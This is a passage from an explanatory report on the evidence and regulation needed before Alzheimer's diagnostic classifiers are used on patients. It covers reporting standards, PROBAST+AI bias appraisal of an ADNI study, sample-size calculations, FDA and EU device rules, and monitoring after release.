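| Evidence | Patients | Compared with | Decision studied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI accuracy | Research volunteers, many of them healthy | Clinicians' labels | None | Share of labels matched |
| PredictND | Memory-clinic patients | The same doctors without the program | Diagnosis and forecast | Match with the follow-up diagnosis, confidence |
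| Indianapolis marker | Primary-care patients aged 65 and over | Clinics giving usual care | Whether to investigate | Tests ordered, new diagnosis codes |
| Fujirebio blood test | People with cognitive impairment | PET or spinal fluid | None | Predictive values |
| Swedish blood-test study | Patients with MCI or dementia | The same doctors before the result | Diagnosis and plan | Match with a blinded expert diagnosis, changed plans |

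Of the three aids, the blood test was cleared on evidence most like an ADNI accuracy, because the FDA compared the test's output with a reference result and did not study doctors' decisions. The main differences are that everyone in the blood test's study was impaired and that the reference standard measured the disease itself. A team with ADNI access could copy both features. The ADNI sample of Vidal and colleagues included 730 people with MCI or dementia who had an amyloid scan, more than the 499 people in the blood test's study. Of the 730, 445 (61%) had significant amyloid, so a classifier that always answered "amyloid" would be right 61% of the time. A classifier's improvement on that baseline would be much better evidence of its value to a memory clinic than its agreement with the CN, MCI and AD labels.

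Measuring the effect on doctors requires new patients, but not necessarily a large trial. PredictND's before-and-after design is cheap, and adding a group of doctors who reassess patients without the program would fix its main weakness. The number of patients needed depends on how often doctors change their predictions. If they change 13% of them, as they did with PredictND, about 400 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain in accuracy, and about 1,100 would give the same chance of detecting a three-point gain.

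## What standards and regulators require before a classifier is used on patients

Regulators compare the evidence for a classifier with what its maker claims it does, and for whom. Neither the FDA nor the European Union lets a classifier onto the market just because its accuracy passes a fixed figure. Research groups have separately written standards for the studies that produce this evidence. Together, the regulations and standards give developers a fairly clear order of work, although the law does not require every step.

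### From a stated use to monitoring

The developer starts by writing down the intended use. Li and colleagues give their models the purpose of "intelligent diagnosis" of Alzheimer's disease, which is too vague to test. A testable version would be to estimate the chance of Alzheimer's disease in people over 60 whom a family doctor has referred to a memory clinic, so that the clinic can decide whom to send for an amyloid test. The developer can then determine which patients the study needs, which diagnosis counts as correct and which errors do the most harm.

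Next, the developer locks the model by fixing the trees or weights, the cut-off and every data preparation step. Li and colleagues rescaled each column by its minimum and maximum in their table and filled in missing values with random forests. A clinic would need those minimums and maximums and the random forests to run their XGBoost model on a new patient, but the paper contains neither. If a team changes any locked part after seeing new data, it has a new model and needs new test data. Lu and colleagues did not use a fully locked model in their Beijing test, because they chose the cut-off on the Chinese data.

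The developer then tests the locked model on data from another source and, if it performs well, on consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry rules, in order of arrival. This keeps anyone from leaving out the puzzling cases. After that, doctors use the model with a few patients under close supervision, and a larger study compares care with and without it. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the product.

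| Step | What the developer has to show | Standard for reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and locked model | Who it is for, and exactly how it computes a result | TRIPOD+AI |
| External validation | Performance on data from another source | TRIPOD+AI |
| Prospective accuracy study | Sensitivity and specificity in consecutive patients | STARD-AI |
| First use in clinics | Doctors can use it safely in their routine | DECIDE-AI |
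| Trial | Effect on decisions or health | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |
| Monitoring after release | Performance has not slipped | Mainly device law |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whatever algorithm the model uses. These include the model's intended purpose and users, and the code or formula that outsiders need to run it. STARD-AI, published in final form in 2025, adapts an older standard for diagnostic accuracy studies to AI. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that readers struggle to judge and compare studies without such guidance.

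The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of how well eye researchers follow it. The items include the system's planned place in the care pathway and its expected effect on patients. CONSORT-AI applies to trial reports and covers the skills users need and the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. That paper recommends that researchers record early on how clinicians review and override a model's advice, without waiting to establish the model's accuracy.

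### A complete report of a flawed study

A paper can follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still describe a bad study. Suppose a team wrote, "We assigned visits to training and test data at random, so most test participants also appear in the training data." That sentence would meet the reporting standard, but the accuracy would still be too high. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist, TRIPOD+AI, "is not a quality appraisal tool". *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) describes a system for scoring how fully papers follow the checklist, and a high score shows only that the reporting is complete.

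Full reporting is still useful because it lets readers find a study's faults. For example, it would have shown whether Li and colleagues split their data by person. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", because a model that works in one place and year may fail in another.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study. It has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how the team measured the model's performance. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the inputs), outcome (the reference diagnosis) and analysis. An assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", then rates the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not require a high rating. The assessor also rates how well the participants, predictors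 and outcome match the intended use.

### The 2024 ADNI study under PROBAST+AI

The table applies the 18 performance questions to the 91% that Li and colleagues report for XGBoost. The intended use is diagnosing new patients in a memory clinic.

| Domain | Main reasons | Risk of bias | Concern about fit with the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | A well-run cohort, but its entry rules kept out many kinds of clinic patients | High | High |
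| Predictors | Standard measurements, plus an archive number that means nothing for a new patient | High | High |
| Outcome | Clinicians used some of the predictors to make the diagnosis | High | High |
| Analysis | No evidence against leakage, data preparation before the split, accuracy as the only measure | High | Not rated |

On a fair reading, 11 of the 18 answers are "no" or "probably no", though another assessor might change one or two. The questions also help identify problems that are easy to miss. One question is whether the interval between measuring the predictors and assessing the outcome was appropriate. In this study, the label is the enrolment diagnosis and many of the test scores come from later visits, so the predictors were often measured after the outcome.

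Staff who rated the CDR at later visits could have known the diagnosis their ratings were meant to help predict. PROBAST+AI includes a question about this, and another about whether the outcome was defined in a similar way for everyone. ADNI changed its cut-offs between phases and added the early-MCI and memory-complaint groups later.

A better analysis of the same data could change most of these answers to "yes", but it could not change ADNI's entry rules. It could remove the overlap between predictors and diagnosis only if the team dropped the cognitive scores or used amyloid results as the label. Hashmi's 2026 model does much better on the analysis questions, but it still has a high risk of bias in the outcome domain because of incorporation bias.

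A high rating means that the 91% may differ systematically from the true accuracy. It does not give the size of the error, and Moons and colleagues point out that bias can lower a result as well as raise it. Li and colleagues' treatment of outliers may have lowered the 91%, although the likely leakage would tend to raise it.

### How many patients a study needs

PROBAST+AI also has a question on sample size. Suppose a developer expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points either way. Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity. The number needed is

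n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. Here that is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the study needs 139 people with the disease. If one in five consecutive patients has it, the developer must enrol 139 / 0.2 = 695 patients.

A study with the minimum of 695 patients would fall short of 139 cases about half the time by chance. A nine-in-ten chance of reaching 139 takes about 765 patients. Halving the margin of error for sensitivity to 2.5 points quadruples the minimum to about 2,770. Specificity is easier to estimate precisely in this setting, because the 556 people without the disease would give a margin of about 2.5 points if specificity were also 90%.

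Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely for subgroups. If one patient in ten belongs to a minority group, the study would include about 14 members of that group with the disease, and the margin of error for their sensitivity would be about 16 percentage points. A developer who wants to claim equal sensitivity for that group has to deliberately recruit more of its members.

Hashmi's test set contained about 40 people with AD, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on sensitivity. The prospective part of the Southampton study had 183 people with AD and a sensitivity of 87%, with a margin of about 5 points. Ordinary clinics could recruit enough patients. Freiburg screened 1,303 referrals in three years. At that rate, if every patient took part, one clinic would recruit 695 patients in 19 months, and four clinics would need five months.

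### Clinical evaluation and the FDA

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published N41, a framework for evaluating medical software. *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026) describes its three parts for manufacturers.

- Valid clinical association: the software's output has an established link to the disease. For a score of brain shrinkage this is well supported, for instance by the autopsy study in which such a score tracked Alzheimer's pathology.
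- Analytical validation: the software turns its input into the right output, and does so reliably. The two-class model tested in London has a problem here, because it classified some people differently on a second scanner.
- Clinical validation: the output serves its stated purpose in the patients and setting the software is for.

Accuracy on ADNI data supports a clinical association, but it counts as clinical validation only if the classifier is intended for people like ADNI's participants, such as volunteers for a drug trial.

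The FDA adopted this framework as guidance in 2017 and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), by Akin Gump, another US law firm, describes that week's changes as leaning towards deregulation. The withdrawal did not abolish the framework, and the EU's guidance on medical software uses nearly the same three parts.

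A company that wants to sell a diagnostic classifier in the United States usually has three routes. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as Fujirebio did for its blood test. A De Novo request is for a new kind of product with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest products. A company that claims its product can only measure brain volumes needs less evidence than one that claims its product can diagnose Alzheimer's disease, which may help to explain why so few volume-measuring products had published studies in people with dementia.

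In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what a submission for an AI device should contain. It covers the product's whole life, from design to maintenance, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. The guidance is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even final FDA guidance makes only nonbinding recommendations. The FDA's August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) applies to generative AI, so it does not cover XGBoost, random forests or SVMs.

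### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. An independent body therefore has to check it before sale. Article 61 also requires a clinical evaluation. Software that works only on laboratory results, such as a classifier of blood proteins, comes under a separate regulation for laboratory tests.

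The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent check. Among other things, manufacturers must train and test on data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. A company that had trained only on ADNI would find it hard to argue that its data were sufficiently representative of a general memory clinic's patients.

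These duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The second date is a year later than in the original Act.

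Until August 2028, a European developer mainly has to satisfy the device regulation, and the rules may change again before then. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* describes a new power for the European Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones for AI. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

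### Software that escapes FDA review

Some decision-support software is not a medical device in US law at all, so its maker needs no clearance. Congress created this exemption in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews the legal criteria. The software must meet all four:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a device that records signals.
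2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

A classifier that analyzes MRI scans fails the first criterion and needs review. It is less clear whether Li and colleagues' model fails it, because other software has already measured the brain volumes the model receives. A product that included the measuring step would be a device.

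Hashmi's model uses only age, sex, education and test scores, so it has a better chance of avoiding review, but the third and fourth criteria are difficult to meet. The FDA's 2022 guidance was strict about software that gives a single answer. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce its rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A label of "AD" may not qualify for this exception, since a doctor usually has several explanations to weigh. A doctor would also need to follow how hundreds of trees produced that label. The SHAP values would help, but a one-line rule on the CDR would meet this requirement far more easily.

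The exemption covers only software for healthcare professionals. The same model in an app for patients or their families would generally be a medical device. The FDA has not examined the accuracy of an exempt model, so a hospital that buys one has to run its own PROBAST+AI appraisal and local test.

### The cost of trials and some alternatives

The Indianapolis trial of a health-record marker included 5,325 patients and a year of follow-up, and its investigators have already built newer markers. If every new version needed such a trial, the results would often arrive after the model was out of date, and patients who could have been diagnosed earlier would not have been.

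The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, and its letter concerns generative AI, but it accepts that rules can also be too loose. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

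The objection is a good reason not to demand a trial for every model, but it hardly applies to the earlier steps. Splitting ADNI by person takes an afternoon of computing. A clinic can also run a prospective accuracy study with almost no extra burden on patients by storing a locked model's predictions without showing them to doctors and later comparing them with the diagnoses. Regulators do not insist on trials either, since the FDA cleared the Fujirebio blood test without one.

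The amount of evidence needed should depend on what happens to the people the model gets wrong. If a clinic uses a classifier only to decide whom to see first, a missed patient waits longer but is still seen, so an accuracy study with close monitoring may be enough. If family doctors use it to decide whom not to refer, it needs a trial, because a missed patient may never see a specialist and nobody will notice the error.

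### Monitoring after release

A clinic can run some checks on a model without knowing its patients' diagnoses. Suppose the clinic sees 100 new patients a month and the model normally flags 20 of them. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a month with more than 32 flagged patients, three standard deviations above normal, would be a clear warning. The cause might be a software update that makes every hippocampus look smaller, or doctors might have begun to refer sicker patients. The clinic can compare the inputs before and after the change, for instance the average hippocampal volume of patients of the same age.

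Accuracy is harder to monitor, because the clinic needs a diagnosis that does not depend on the model. If the clinic sends only flagged patients for an amyloid test, it learns how many of the positive results were right but not how many cases the model missed, so it also has to test a random sample of the others. Doctors who have seen the model's output may lean towards it in their final diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate each year. To prevent this, a doctor who has not seen the output needs to diagnose some of the patients.

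When monitoring finds a fault, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model, but a significant change to a locked model would normally need a new submission. The FDA now accepts a plan for such changes in advance. According to Rebecca Gwilt's *FDA’s New Playbook for AI in Medical Devices*, the plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test and release each one, and assesses the risks. A company could use such a plan to retrain a classifier for a new scanner, provided sensitivity on a fixed set of local patients stayed above a stated minimum. The plan would not cover extending the classifier from memory clinics to family practices, because that is a new intended use and needs its own evidence.
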